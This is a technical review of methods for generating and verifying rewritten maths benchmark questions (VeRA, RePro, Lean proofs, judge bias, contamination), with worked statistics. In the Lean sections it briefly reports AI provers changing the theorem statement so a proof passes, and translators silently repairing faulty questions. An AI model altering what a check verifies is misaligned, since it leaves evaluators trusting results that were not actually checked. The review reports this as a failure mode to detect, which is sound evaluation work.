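A filter that keeps only the variants a solver gets right also removes valid ones that are too hard for it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 valid variants are easy and 300 are hard. The solver answers all the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so the filter keeps 850. A tested model that also answers all the easy ones and half of the hard ones, but whose failures are independent of the solver's, would score 85% on the full set and about 91% on the filtered one. If it scores 95% on the seed questions, the filter makes a true drop of 10 points look like a drop of about 4.

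Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier may discard valid but difficult questions. The loss seems to have been small for AIME, since the published scores are consistent with a set of 28 of each year's 30 problems. Retrying with a different hidden number kept most problems in the set, but it also favoured versions that Gemini 3 Flash could solve.

Some filters instead use solvers to select questions of medium difficulty. R-Zero keeps a question if a solver gives its most common answer in 30% to 80% of attempts. This rule favours faulty questions, because an ambiguous or contradictory question often produces several different answers. In round five, 39.5% of questions were valid before the filter and 27.6% after it. Faulty questions were therefore about 1.7 times as likely as valid ones to pass the filter.

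Removing questions that every model solves has a similar effect. In *EternalMath*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with questions generated from recent mathematics papers, and labelled a question "hard" if at most one model solved it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and every model solves 600 of the valid ones. Removing those 600 raises the invalid rate from 2% to 5%, and most of the invalid questions will end up in the "hard" group. Experts in a blind audit agreed with 98 of 100 randomly chosen EternalMath questions, so the overall invalid rate is probably low, but a separate audit of the hard group would be more informative.

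The simplest way to limit these effects is to have people review doubtful questions instead of deleting them, as MATH-Perturb did when o1-mini disagreed with an answer key. If there are too many to read, the evaluator can read a random sample of the rejected variants and estimate how many were valid. Giving the judge a worked solution, as in the Putnam pipeline, also makes it depend less on its own ability to solve the problem. An evaluator who does filter should report coverage separately for easy and hard seeds, so that readers can see whether the hard ones were filtered out.

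### Judges related to the models they test

A judge may favour models from its own family without recognising them. If it reads an ambiguous question one way, it will accept an answer key based on that reading, and related models are more likely to give the same answer. Suppose 5% of variants have this fault. A related model matches 80% of their keys and an unrelated one 10%, while both score 97% on valid questions. The faulty variants lower the two models' overall scores by 0.85 and 4.35 points respectively, so the related model appears 3.5 points more robust.

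This could explain a pattern in the ReverseMath results. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote and checked all the questions, and three of the 20 tested models were from Google's Gemma 3 family. On GSM8K, all three Gemma models did better on the reversed questions than on the seeds, but only two of the other 17 models did. Across all six benchmarks, the Gemma models improved in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the others in 41 of 102. The Gemma models may instead be better at this kind of problem, or Gemini's writing style may suit them even when the question is valid. Repeating the test with questions written and checked by another company's model would help separate these explanations.

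The Putnam results show no obvious sign of the same bias. OpenAI's o3 wrote and judged the kernel variants and was also one of the models tested. Its accuracy fell by 12.9 points, less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (14.9) or Grok 4's (14.6), but it started from a lower score, and its loss was the largest of the three as a share of seed accuracy, at 25%.

Evaluators can avoid the most direct conflict by choosing writer and judge models from families they are not testing. This is difficult when a study covers most of the leading developers, and one model may have been trained on another's output even if they come from different companies. A more practical design uses judges from two or three families and reports scores separately for the variants each judge accepts. If a model's score drops much less on the variants accepted by a judge from its own family, human reviewers should check the questions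 on which the judges disagreed.

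## Computing the answer with a program, 2026

A model that solves or judges each new variant can make a new mistake each time. If a program calculates the answers instead, an evaluator can check the program once and use it for every variant. Qian and colleagues built VarBench this way, with people reviewing the programs. Cheng and colleagues published VeRA in February 2026 and revised the paper in November. VeRA has a language model write the programs and keeps those that pass automatic checks.

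### From one question to a family of questions

VeRA turns each seed question into an executable specification with three parts. The template is the question text with slots for names and numbers, and the generator draws values for those slots. The answer program checks whether the values are permitted and calculates the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5, which Cheng and colleagues call the teacher, writes all three parts.

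In the apple question, Alice has *n* apples and gives away *k*. The limits 0 < *k* < *n* < 100 allow 4,851 pairs of numbers and exclude degenerate questions in which she gives away none or all of her apples. If the generator draws Maria, Tom, 9 and 4, the answer program confirms that these values are permitted and returns 5 as the answer key. VeRA discards any draw that the program rejects.

The specification also stores the seed's values, *n* = 5 and *k* = 2. The program must return the seed's published answer, 3, when given these values. A program that added the two numbers would return 7 and fail. Once a specification passes, generating another question and its answer key takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needs no language model.

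VeRA produces two kinds of variant. An equivalent variant keeps the seed's calculation but may change the numbers, names, wording or language. A hardened variant changes the calculation. For example, Alice then buys *m* more apples, and the program returns *n* − *k* + *m*. If she buys 4, the answer is 7, but there is no published answer to check it against.

### The automatic checks

An equivalent variant has to pass four checks:

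1. The code runs within limits on time and memory.
2. The answer program returns the seed's known answer from the seed's values.
3. The generator produces new values that the answer program accepts.
4. A language model reads the completed question and finds no language errors, contradictions or ambiguity.

When a check fails, GPT-5 receives a description of the failure and writes a new version, with up to 20 attempts per seed. On Beyond-AIME, a set of 100 difficult competition-style problems, the first attempt worked for 63 seeds, and retries raised the total to 89.

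For the other 11, the pipeline reused the seed question and labelled it as a fallback so that evaluators would not mistake it for a new variant.

VeRA covered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and all 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. *VAR-MATH* (2025), an earlier set of templated competition problems, covered 24 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 25 of the 30 from 2025. Writing VeRA's specifications cost about $100 for GSM8K, or 8 cents per seed, and about $3,000 for 270 AIME problems, or $11 per seed.

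Hardened variants have no known answer to use in the second check, so a model judge, also GPT-5, tests the program's answer instead. In each of five trials, the judge is given the seed's solution, the new question and one candidate answer. The candidate is the program's answer in two trials and a slightly altered answer in the other three. The variant passes if, in at least four trials, the judge accepts the program's answer or rejects an altered one. A judge that accepted everything would be right in only two trials, and one that rejected everything in only three, so neither could pass a variant.

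A higher pass mark excludes more variants with wrong keys, but also more with correct ones. If the judge were right in 90% of trials, independently, a pass mark of four would accept 92% of variants with a correct key and 14% of those with a wrong key. A pass mark of five would accept 59% and 0.7%, respectively. Cheng and colleagues compared both marks with human judgements on 50 AIME items. A mark of four led to one false acceptance and three false rejections, while a mark of five led to no false acceptances and fourteen false rejections.

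A separate experiment shows that a single judge can be unreliable on hard mathematics. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, judged 195 proposed answers to 58 competition problems. On average, only 55% of the answers it accepted were correct. When five copies with different checking instructions debated each answer, the share rose to 92.5%, but the debate took up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one. VeRA's hardened variants were not checked by such a debate.

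### What the experts found

Experts read all 220 equivalent items that the researchers used from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Beyond-AIME, and found no errors. Excluding the 11 fallbacks leaves 209 variants, which puts the invalid rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence. Variants from the same specification share a program and may share its faults, so counting each of the 149 specifications only once raises the bound to 2.0%.

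These bounds are useful mainly for further questions drawn from the same specifications. The experts read every competition variant in the test itself, so only faults they overlooked could have affected those scores. The GSM8K variants had only the automatic checks.

The hardened candidates did much worse. Only 1,733 of the 2,299 (75%) passed the first audit. Repairs saved another 454, for a total of 2,187, and the researchers dropped the remaining 112. The automatic checks had not been enough for about a quarter of the candidates, although the researchers had promised hard questions with reliable answers and no human involvement in the February version of the paper. Cheng and colleagues later released the audited sets along with their code.

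The pass rates in the table are from before any repairs. The 79% is calculated from the published totals. The accuracy figures are averages over 16 models. The hardened scores are from after the audit, except in the first row.

| Source of the seeds | Hardened candidates | Passed first audit | Accuracy on seeds | Accuracy on hardened variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 1,321 | 79% | 89.8% | 73.6% |
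| AIME 2024, second paper | 70 | 90.0% | 84.9% | 68.7% |
| Beyond-AIME | 500 | 73.0% | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| AMO-Bench (olympiad-style) | 244 | 63.5% | 31.8% | 44.6% |

Checking the program's output against the known seed answer probably explains a large part of the difference between the two kinds of variant. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that calculates the wrong quantity will rarely return the right answer by chance. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of this check, because a hardened variant also needs a new calculation, which gives GPT-5 more chances to make a mistake.

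The check is much weaker for questions with small answers, such as the robe question in VarBench, because a wrong program can more easily return the right number. GSM8K has many such questions, and its variants are the ones no expert read.

Code can run without an error message and still produce an invalid variant if it calculates incorrectly, accepts values it should reject, or calculates something other than what the question asks. In the hardened apple question, a program might subtract the *m* apples Alice buys, allow her to give away more than she has, or return her total when the template asks for Bob's. Checking the seed's answer would probably catch the calculation error in an equivalent variant. It would miss the other two errors, because the seed's values are permitted and the check doesn't involve the template.

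The flaws had little effect on average scores. On the hardened Beyond-AIME problems, 27% of candidates failed the first audit, but accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 59.5% after the repairs. If the models were as accurate on the sound candidates as on the corrected set, they must have matched the answer key on about 57% of the flawed ones. Many of the flaws may have been small enough that models still gave the intended answer. Others were in problems the models could not solve in any form.

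The pipeline also made a separate pool of up to five hardened candidates per seed and kept the one a judge considered hardest. The selected problems passed the first audit less often on all three sources where the researchers tried this (78.6% for AIME 2024, 69.0% for Beyond-AIME and 54.0% for AMO-Bench). Selecting for difficulty therefore seems to have favoured flawed questions here too, though less strongly than in the adversarial attacks. After the audit, the selected problems were still 4 to 10 points harder than the other hardened ones, so flaws do not explain the whole gap.

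### Scores on seeds and fresh variants

Cheng and colleagues then tested 16 models on the seeds and their equivalent variants, with five attempts at each question. The last column shows how many of the 16 did worse on the variants.

| Source | Seeds | Variants | Accuracy on seeds | Accuracy on variants | Change in points | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2,638 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 |
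| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 60 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 60 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 |

The researchers attribute the AIME drops to the models having seen these problems, or close copies, in training. GSM8K and Beyond-AIME serve as controls. If the pipeline often produced faulty variants, scores should have fallen there as well. GSM8K alone would be a poor control because its problems are much simpler, but Beyond-AIME is harder than AIME and far less widely used. Excluding Beyond-AIME's 11 fallbacks changes its drop only from 1.0 to about 1.2 points.

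The audit more directly rules out faulty variants as the main cause of the drop. Even if no model's answer ever matched a faulty answer key, a 14-point drop would require at least 10 of the 60 AIME 2024 variants to be invalid, and the experts would have had to miss all of them.

Comparing scores across years also gives evidence of familiarity, without rewriting any questions. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 problems than expected from the human results. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition. They also found eight AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, so some of that year's problems may have been familiar even to models trained before the competition.

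### Other explanations for the AIME drop

New values can make a problem harder even if the method stays the same. In one AIME 2024 seed, each corner of a regular octagon is randomly red or blue, and the solver must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red. Such a rotation always exists with three or fewer blue corners and never exists with five or more, so only the 70 colourings with exactly four blue corners need checking.

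The variant uses a 12-sided polygon with green and purple corners. The solver now has to check 2,211 colourings, those with four, five or six purple corners. Gemini 3 Pro solved the seed but went wrong at five purple corners in the variant. Cheng and colleagues present this error as the model reusing the seed's solution outside its range, but the variant also requires much more work.

Another of their examples is better evidence. The task in the seed is to count the ways to place white and black chips in a 5-by-5 grid so that chips in the same row or column match in colour and no more can be added. The variant has four red chips, three purple chips and a grid of two cells side by side. Both cells must be red or both purple, so the answer is 2. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking solved the seed but answered 5 to the variant, which would be correct for a 2-by-2 grid with the same chips. Extra work cannot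 explain this error, because the variant is far easier than the seed.

The researchers found that the edits to the two AIME years were about the same size, with average scores of 0.28 and 0.30 on a scale that combines changes to numbers and text. They acknowledge that the scale does not measure difficulty. A small edit, such as changing 8 corners to 12, can still change how hard a problem is.

The hardened variants suggest a more general concern. Across the four sources, Cheng and colleagues found that

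accuracy on hardened variants ≈ 30 + 0.47 × accuracy on seeds

Hardening therefore made problems with high seed scores harder and those with low seed scores easier, with no change at about 57%. For seeds at 84.46%, the formula gives 69.7%, close to the 70.25% that the models scored on the *equivalent* variants of AIME 2024. For Beyond-AIME, it gives 57.4%, and the models scored 57.3%. If new values also move competition problems towards medium difficulty, AIME scores would fall even if the models were not familiar with the original problems. The effect would not show up on Beyond-AIME, because its seed scores are already near 57%.

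The match may be a coincidence. Equivalent variants keep the seed's calculation, GSM8K does not follow the formula at all, and familiarity with the AIME seeds may have affected the fit. The formula also predicts drops of 15 points for AIME 2024 and 12 for AIME 2025, but the measured drops differ by 7 points rather than 3. One would expect this larger difference if models knew the older problems better.

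But each AIME year has only 30 seeds. The published 95% interval for the 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, accounts for differences between models but not for the small number of problems. All 16 models answered the same variants, so a few unusually hard ones would lower every model's score. If the drop varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 30 seeds would have a standard error of 5.5 points, and the difference between the two years would have a standard error of 7.7. The 14-point drop would still be clearly above zero, but the 7-point difference between the years could easily be due to chance.

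The choice of teacher matters less. Scores dropped by 12.8 points on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the variants, and by 15.1 and 6.3 when Claude Opus 4.6 did. A quirk of GPT-5's writing is therefore unlikely to have caused the result. But these repeats use the same 60 seed problems, so the uncertainty from the small sample remains.

GPT-5 was also one of the 16 models. On the equivalent AIME 2024 variants it lost 15.3 points, slightly more than average, so writing the questions gave it no visible advantage. The evidence is less clear for the hardened variants, which it both wrote and judged. Before the audit, its score on Beyond-AIME rose by 9.6 points from the seeds to the hardened variants, the largest gain of any model, while the average rose by 0.4. On the older AIME problems, it lost about as much as the other models.

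Cheng and colleagues suggest a stronger test: running the pipeline on an old problem set and on one published after every model's training data ends. If familiarity causes the drop, only the old set should show it. The two sets should also have similar seed accuracy, so that a drift towards middling difficulty would affect both. Even then, the drop would not capture every benefit of earlier exposure. Balunovic and colleagues point out that a rewritten problem still relies on the same reasoning pattern, so a model that has memorised the method may solve the variant too.

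### Fewer shared misses on GSM8K

Rewriting also seems to have removed some of GSM8K's faulty questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every seed and one variant of it, once each. Both models missed 28 of the seeds (2.12%) but only 10 of the variants (0.76%). If their errors on the seeds had been unrelated, the models would have missed only one or two of the same seeds, so many of the 28 are probably faulty or unusually hard.

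Shared misses measure faults only indirectly, because two models can both match a faulty key or both fail a valid question. The drop also does not show how the rewriting repaired the questions. When a seed's published answer is wrong, the program must reproduce the error to pass the check against that answer. In the GSM8K question where two people each eat 4 apples a day, a program that correctly returned 8 would fail, because the published solution adds 4 and 1 to get 5. GPT-5 could pass by copying the mistake or by changing the wording until 5 was correct. If it had usually copied the mistakes, both models would probably still have missed those variants.

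Repairs of this kind also weaken GSM8K as a control, because the small rise in the table could hide a small true drop.

### When the wording and the code disagree

A program can check that its inputs are permitted and its arithmetic is correct, but it cannot check what the sentence means to a reader.

One of the hardened examples in the VeRA paper shows how a question's wording and its code can fail to match. The seed question, from AIME 2024, describes a triangle *ABC* whose inscribed circle has centre *I* and radius *r*, and whose circumscribed circle has centre *O* and radius *R*. The lines *IA* and *OI* are perpendicular, and the solver must find *AB* × *AC*. The answer is 6*Rr*, or 468 for *R* = 13 and *r* = 6.

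The hardened version replaces the right angle with "∠(IA, OI) = 60°" and sets *R* = 15 and *r* = 5. The February version of the paper gives the answer as 600, which is correct if the angle at *I* between the directions to *A* and to *O* is 60°. But two lines that cross at 60° also cross at 120°, so the angle at *I* could be either. Triangles exist for both angles, and the answer for 120° is 375. Reading *IA* and *OI* as vectors, from *I* to *A* and from *O* to *I*, also gives 375.

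Checking the program against the seed's known answer would not reveal the problem. Two perpendicular lines form the same angle on both sides, so a program using either reading would return 468 from the seed's values. A judge that used the same reading as the program would accept 600 and reject nearby numbers. The November version mentions an "angle convention" in the program, but the question is valid only if its wording specifies which angle to use.

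Someone who solved the question without seeing the program could find this fault, especially if several people solved it and some answered 600 and others 375. The hardened apple question needs the same check. If the template says that Alice buys *m* bags of apples, the program still returns *n* − *k* + *m*, with no error in its calculations.

VeRA is also limited to questions whose answers a program can calculate from the values in the slots. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Cheng and colleagues had language models validate the answers instead. Average accuracy was 79.27% on the seeds and 79.42% on 871 variants. They report this result separately and do not use it as a control, because no program had calculated the answers.

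## Proving the answer in Lean, 2026

An answer program like VeRA's can run without error and still calculate the wrong quantity. A proof is a stronger safeguard because it must show that the answer is correct. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions or earlier steps.

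In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published RePro, which keeps a rewritten question only if Lean has checked a proof of its answer.

### From a rewritten question to a checked proof

RePro has six stages:

1. **Rewrite.** The language model Qwen3-Max changes the seed's numbers, conditions, logical structure or story. Its instructions are to keep the method, the difficulty and the type of answer, and not to solve the new question.
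2. **Screen.** The same model solves the new question and looks for ambiguity, contradictions and unrealistic conditions. Any doubt should lead to rejection.
3. **Translate.** Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B, a model trained for this task, turns the question into a Lean statement that includes a proposed answer. Lean then confirms that the statement follows the rules of the language.
4. **Compare.** Qwen3-Max judges three times whether the question and the Lean statement have the same quantities, conditions and target. All three verdicts must be "Consistent", or RePro discards the translation and tries again.
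5. **Prove.** Goedel-Prover-V2-8B makes up to three attempts at a proof, and Lean checks them. A proof that contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, does not count.
6. **Match.** A model copies the answer from the proof without calculating anything, then checks that it is the quantity the question asks for. For example, if a question wants the sum of two unknowns, and the proof shows that they are 3 and 4 and add up to 7, only 7 passes.

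Asking for three verdicts in stage 4 probably adds little. RePro runs the judge at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most likely next word, so three calls with the same input will usually give the same verdict. The judge is also the model that wrote and screened the question, so it may repeat an earlier misreading.

### The inverse-function example

One seed question defines *f*(*x*) = 3*x* − 8 and asks where *f* equals its inverse. The answer is 4. The variant defines *g*(*x*) = 5*x* − 12 and asks for all real numbers at which *g* equals its inverse. With *h* as the name for the inverse, the Lean statement amounts to this:

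g(x) = 5x − 12, h(x) = (x + 12)/5, and {x : g(x) = h(x)} = {3}

The last part is a claim about the whole set of solutions, so the proof must show that 3 is a solution and that there are no others. The number 3 is a solution because *g*(3) and *h*(3) are both 3. It is the only one because if 5*x* − 12 = (*x* + 12)/5, then 25*x* − 60 = *x* + 12, so 24*x* = 72 and *x* = 3.

Proving only that *g*(3) = *h*(3) would be easier, but it would not rule out other solutions. If a question asked for all solutions of *x*² = 9, a proof that 3 works would miss −3. Similarly, when a RePro question asks for the smallest value that meets a condition, the proof must also show that no smaller value does.

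Even with the stronger statement, Lean doesn't check that *h* is the inverse of *g*. The translator defined *h*(*x*) as (*x* + 12)/5, and the proof relies on that definition. The formula is correct here, but if the translator had written (*x* − 12)/5, the solution set would have been {2}, and Lean would have accepted a proof of that. The answer key would then have been wrong, and only the comparison in stage 4 could have caught the error. The translator could have removed this risk by adding *g*(*h*(*x*)) = *x*, for every *x*, to the claims to be proved.

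### What Lean proves and what a model judges

In RePro, Lean proves that the answer is correct for the formal statement, but a language model judges whether that statement means the same as the question. Zhou and colleagues describe this comparison as a conservative filter, not a proof of equivalence.

The same gap exists in benchmarks that test how well models write Lean proofs. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked five of these benchmarks and found missing conditions, omitted parts of questions and contradictory premises. Some faults came from Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero in Lean. If Alice has 2 apples and gives away 5, a translation that used natural numbers would let Lean prove that she has none left.

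Requiring a proof removes some translation errors but not others. If an error makes the statement false, no proof exists, so RePro loses a variant but does not accept a faulty one. If the error weakens the claim or makes the premises contradictory, the statement becomes easier to prove, so the error can remain.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a weakened claim. The question asks how many children share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation left out the 4, leaving only the condition that the answer divides 12, so Lean accepts a proof for 6 as well as for 3. The researchers use such cases to test translations. If a question has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two, the translation must be wrong.

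The test flagged 5.4% of all statements from three openly available translators. Only 46% of the statements had a proof for any answer, so the test flagged about 12% of those that could pass a proof check. For Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, a larger version of RePro's translator, that share was about 8% on MATH-500. The true rates are probably higher, because the test misses faulty statements that allow only one answer, and the prover may fail to prove a second answer.

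A model judge would catch most of these faults. Lin and colleagues gave 225 flagged statements, including some from further runs, to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and both models wrongly passed the same 17. A weak statement can also come with a correct answer, as in the candies example, where 3 is correct. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the translating, only about 1% of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong, even without a judge. Wrong answer keys are therefore probably rare in RePro's final set, though the proofs alone do not rule them out.

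A translator can also hide a faulty question by repairing it. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered valid steps of mathematical reasoning to make them invalid, then had eight models translate them into Lean. The four models trained specifically for translation, including one from the Goedel family, often produced a provable statement. The general-purpose models did this much less often.

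If this happened in RePro, Lean would check the repaired version while the tested models received the faulty one. Stage 2's screening and stage 4's comparison should catch many such cases. The study also used single reasoning steps, so its rates may not apply to whole questions.

Judging translations is still difficult for the best models. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 197 statements from large Lean projects, and the most accurate, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time. Those statements depend on definitions spread over many files, so models would probably judge school mathematics more accurately.

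### What the 100% figure covers

Zhou and colleagues report that 100% of RePro's variants are well-defined, feasible and paired with a correct key. This is largely true by definition, because RePro kept only the variants that passed these checks, so it does not mean that Qwen3-Max rewrites questions without error. The independent evidence is the human check described earlier, which found no faults in 600 of RePro's variants.

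This also affects the comparison with older rewriting methods. Auto-Dataset and ITD returned a variant for every seed, whereas RePro discarded its failures. Zhou and colleagues show that the older methods also produced wrong answer keys on the seeds that RePro could rewrite, so easier seeds do not explain the difference. But if an evaluator kept only the older methods' variants that passed the same proof check, those methods would also score 100%, though they would cover fewer seeds.

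### How many seeds yield a proved variant

RePro's coverage falls steeply as the questions get harder.

| Seed questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.31% |
| MATH, level 1 | 92.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 75.8% |
| MATH, level 3 | 73.9% |
| MATH, level 4 | 57.1% |
| MATH, level 5 | 33.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 |

The published coverage for MATH as a whole is 59.16%. Without the sample's extra weight on hard problems, it would be about 67%.

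Coverage depends on the models as well as the questions. On GSM8K, it was 76.21% with one attempt at each proof and 88.31% with three. Replacing Qwen3-Max with the much smaller Qwen3-8B as rewriter and screener lowered it to 58.87%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B found fewer proofs than Goedel's prover, but more than 94% of its failures contained stray text that broke the Lean code, so they are weak evidence about the mathematics.

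A missing proof is therefore weak evidence that a question is faulty or an answer wrong. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, make the same point about using Lean to choose between answers. On MATH-500, they obtained a proof for only 28% of problems with one translator and 79% with another. They read the weaker translator's proofs and judged only about 43% faithful to the problem. Some of the others proved trivial statements of the form *X* = *X*.

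### Newer provers and the limit on coverage

Newer provers are much stronger than those RePro used. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) breaks a theorem into smaller claims, tries to prove each one, and revises the plan when some proofs fail. It proved 75.6% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems already written in Lean, at about $0.44 per problem. The paper lists Goedel-Prover-V2, the family RePro used, at 13.0%.

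A pipeline that starts from ordinary text also has to translate the question into Lean. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for all 93 problems in AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT competition, and obtained a Lean-checked proof of the correct answer to each. RePro had produced no variants from the AIME 2025 problems. *Magenta* did not have to rewrite the problems, but its results suggest that the difficulty of finding proofs no longer prevents pipelines from producing variants at this level.

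Translation into Lean is now the greater obstacle. Goedel's 32B translator produced an acceptable statement on the first try for about 42% of the AIME 2026 problems, and some problems took around 120 tries. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on the first try for about 66% and needed at most six tries for any problem.

As in the repair loop for the Putnam problems, many retries give a judge more chances to accept something faulty. In a trial without a judge, Magenta returned proofs for 11 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, five of them for wrong answers. With the judge, it returned 19 proofs, all for the correct answer. This is strong evidence that the judge helps, but 19 proofs without an error are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. Leang and colleagues could detect the wrong answers because the competition's answers are public, but a new variant has no published answer to check against.

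Magenta also includes a check called SafeVerify, which rejects a proof if its theorem differs from the statement the judge approved. Provers sometimes change the theorem. In one of RePro's failed attempts, DeepSeek's prover changed a landlord's annual profit in the statement from $3,600 to 3600/12.

### How keeping only provable questions biases the drop

Even if every proved variant is valid, the proved variants may not be typical of all valid ones. Suppose 1,000 seeds each have a valid variant. On 600 of the variants, which are about as hard as their seeds, a model's accuracy falls by 2 points. On the other 400, which are harder, it falls by 20 points. The true drop is 9.2 points. If the prover succeeds on 540 (90%) of the first group but only 120 (30%) of the harder group, the measured drop is only 5.3 points.

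RePro compares each variant with its own seed, so both sides of the comparison use the same seeds. This does not remove the bias, because RePro generates another variant whenever one fails, which favours versions with short proofs.

Selection can also make a drop look larger. Qwen2-1.5B, one of the small models Zhou and colleagues tested, lost more accuracy on easy MATH problems than on harder ones, and easy problems are more likely to yield a proved variant. If the first three levels had equal numbers of seeds, its average drop would be 14.5 points, or 15.0 with the levels weighted by coverage. Zhou and colleagues avoid this effect by reporting each level separately, with about 200 variants in each, but selection within a level remains.

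An evaluator can check for this bias by comparing models' accuracy on seeds that yielded a proved variant with their accuracy on other seeds at the same level. Much higher accuracy on the first group would mean the proved set covers an easier part of the benchmark. To estimate the effect on the drop, people would have to confirm answers for a sample of the unproved variants and test the models on those too.

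### Accuracy on the proved variants

Zhou and colleagues tested 13 small open models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Many did worse on the variants. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on level 1 of MATH, 12.0 on level 2 and 10.5 on level 3. Llama-3.2-3B did worse at every level, by up to 15.1 points.

Invalid variants cannot plausibly explain the largest of these drops. They can lower a score by no more than the share of variants that are invalid, so more than a fifth of the level 1 variants would have to be invalid. The human auditors found no faults in a sample of 100. Chance is also unlikely to explain the drop. If Qwen2-1.5B's result differed between seed and variant in 40% of the pairs, a drop based on 200 pairs would have a standard error of about 4 points. Smaller changes are harder to interpret, because 13 models at five levels give 65 comparisons, and some will show a drop of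 several points by chance.

Other models gained accuracy on some levels. Zhou and colleagues looked at level 4 problems that models were more likely to solve after rewriting, and found that the new wording was often clearer. In one seed, Annie and Barbara agree to meet halfway between their locations, but Barbara has misread the map. The solver must find the difference in *x*-coordinates between "where they agreed to meet" and "where they should actually meet". In the variant, these phrases become the "originally planned meeting point" and the "correct meeting point", which makes it easier to see that the solver needs two midpoints.

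Easier arithmetic may have contributed to the gains, along with clearer wording. In another seed, 16*x*² + 36*x* + 56 and (*mx* + *n*)² differ only in their constant term, and the task is to find *mn*. The variant makes it explicit that the other coefficients are identical, which Zhou and colleagues say makes the condition clearer without making the algebra easier. But *n* is 4.5 in the seed and the corresponding number in the variant is 6, so the arithmetic is slightly easier.

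The researchers also tested whether simple features of the rewrites could explain the drops. They averaged each question's drop over all the models, then calculated the Spearman correlation between these averages and each feature. Spearman correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feature | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Change in question length | 0.000 |
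| Difference in wording | −0.031 |
| Change in the size of the numbers | 0.014 |
| Change in solution length | 0.101 |
| Length of the Lean proof | 0.135 |
| Length of the variant's solution | 0.173 |

Longer questions and larger numbers therefore do not seem to explain the drops. Questions with longer solutions and proofs had slightly larger drops, so some variants may have been harder. With about 1,000 questions, these last three correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak.

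The correlation with proof length may understate the effect of difficulty. RePro had already discarded the questions whose proofs it could not find, and many of those probably needed long proofs. With fewer long proofs in the set, a link between proof length and the drop would be harder to detect.

Zhou and colleagues write that the drops in accuracy may reflect memorisation or reliance on patterns specific to a benchmark, but that harder reasoning remains a plausible explanation. They do not conclude that contamination caused the drops. They say that claiming this directly would require searching for the benchmark questions in the models' training data or other large text collections, which this study did not do.

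## Auditing a finished test set, 2025 to 2026

Some faults are found only after a test set is in use. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones in the June 2026 version, together 42% of the original set. After publication, an auditor can also use the results of many models, which the question writers lacked, to decide which questions to reread first.

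### Finding faults in the pattern of results

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) borrows its method from educational testing. It starts from the usual practice of reporting one average score per model, which makes sense if the score captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, so that two models with the same score are equally able whichever questions they solved. If results on different questions are also independent once ability is fixed, they must follow the Rasch model, the formula that RIDE used to estimate difficulty.

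In the Rasch model, a more able model is more likely to solve every question. Models that solve one question should therefore tend to solve the others and to have a high total score. Truong and colleagues measure this in three ways, none of which should come out negative:

- The item-total correlation compares the models' results on a question with their total scores.
- The tetrachoric correlation compares two questions. It treats each pass or fail as a hidden continuous score above or below a cutoff, and estimates how closely the two hidden scores are related. The researchers average it over all the other questions.
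- The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

The tetrachoric correlation between two questions has the same sign as *ad* − *bc*, where *a* is the share of models that solve both questions, *b* the share that solve only the first, *c* the share that solve only the second, and *d* the share that solve neither.

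Reviewers, most of them subject experts, read the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations on each of nine benchmarks. The highest fault rate on any benchmark was 42 of 50 (84%), which counts scoring errors as well as faults in questions and answer keys. For comparison, earlier reviewers had found 88 faults in the 997 GSM8K questions in the study, so 50 questions chosen at random would contain about four.

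One of the faulty GSM8K questions asks how much four girls raised. Kim raised $750, Alexandra $430, Maryam $700 and Sarah $300, which makes $2,180, but the published solution counts Sarah's amount as $400 and gets $2,280. Faults other than arithmetic errors can also favour weaker models. A question in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench asks, in heavy slang, for a scheming "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that didn't know the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

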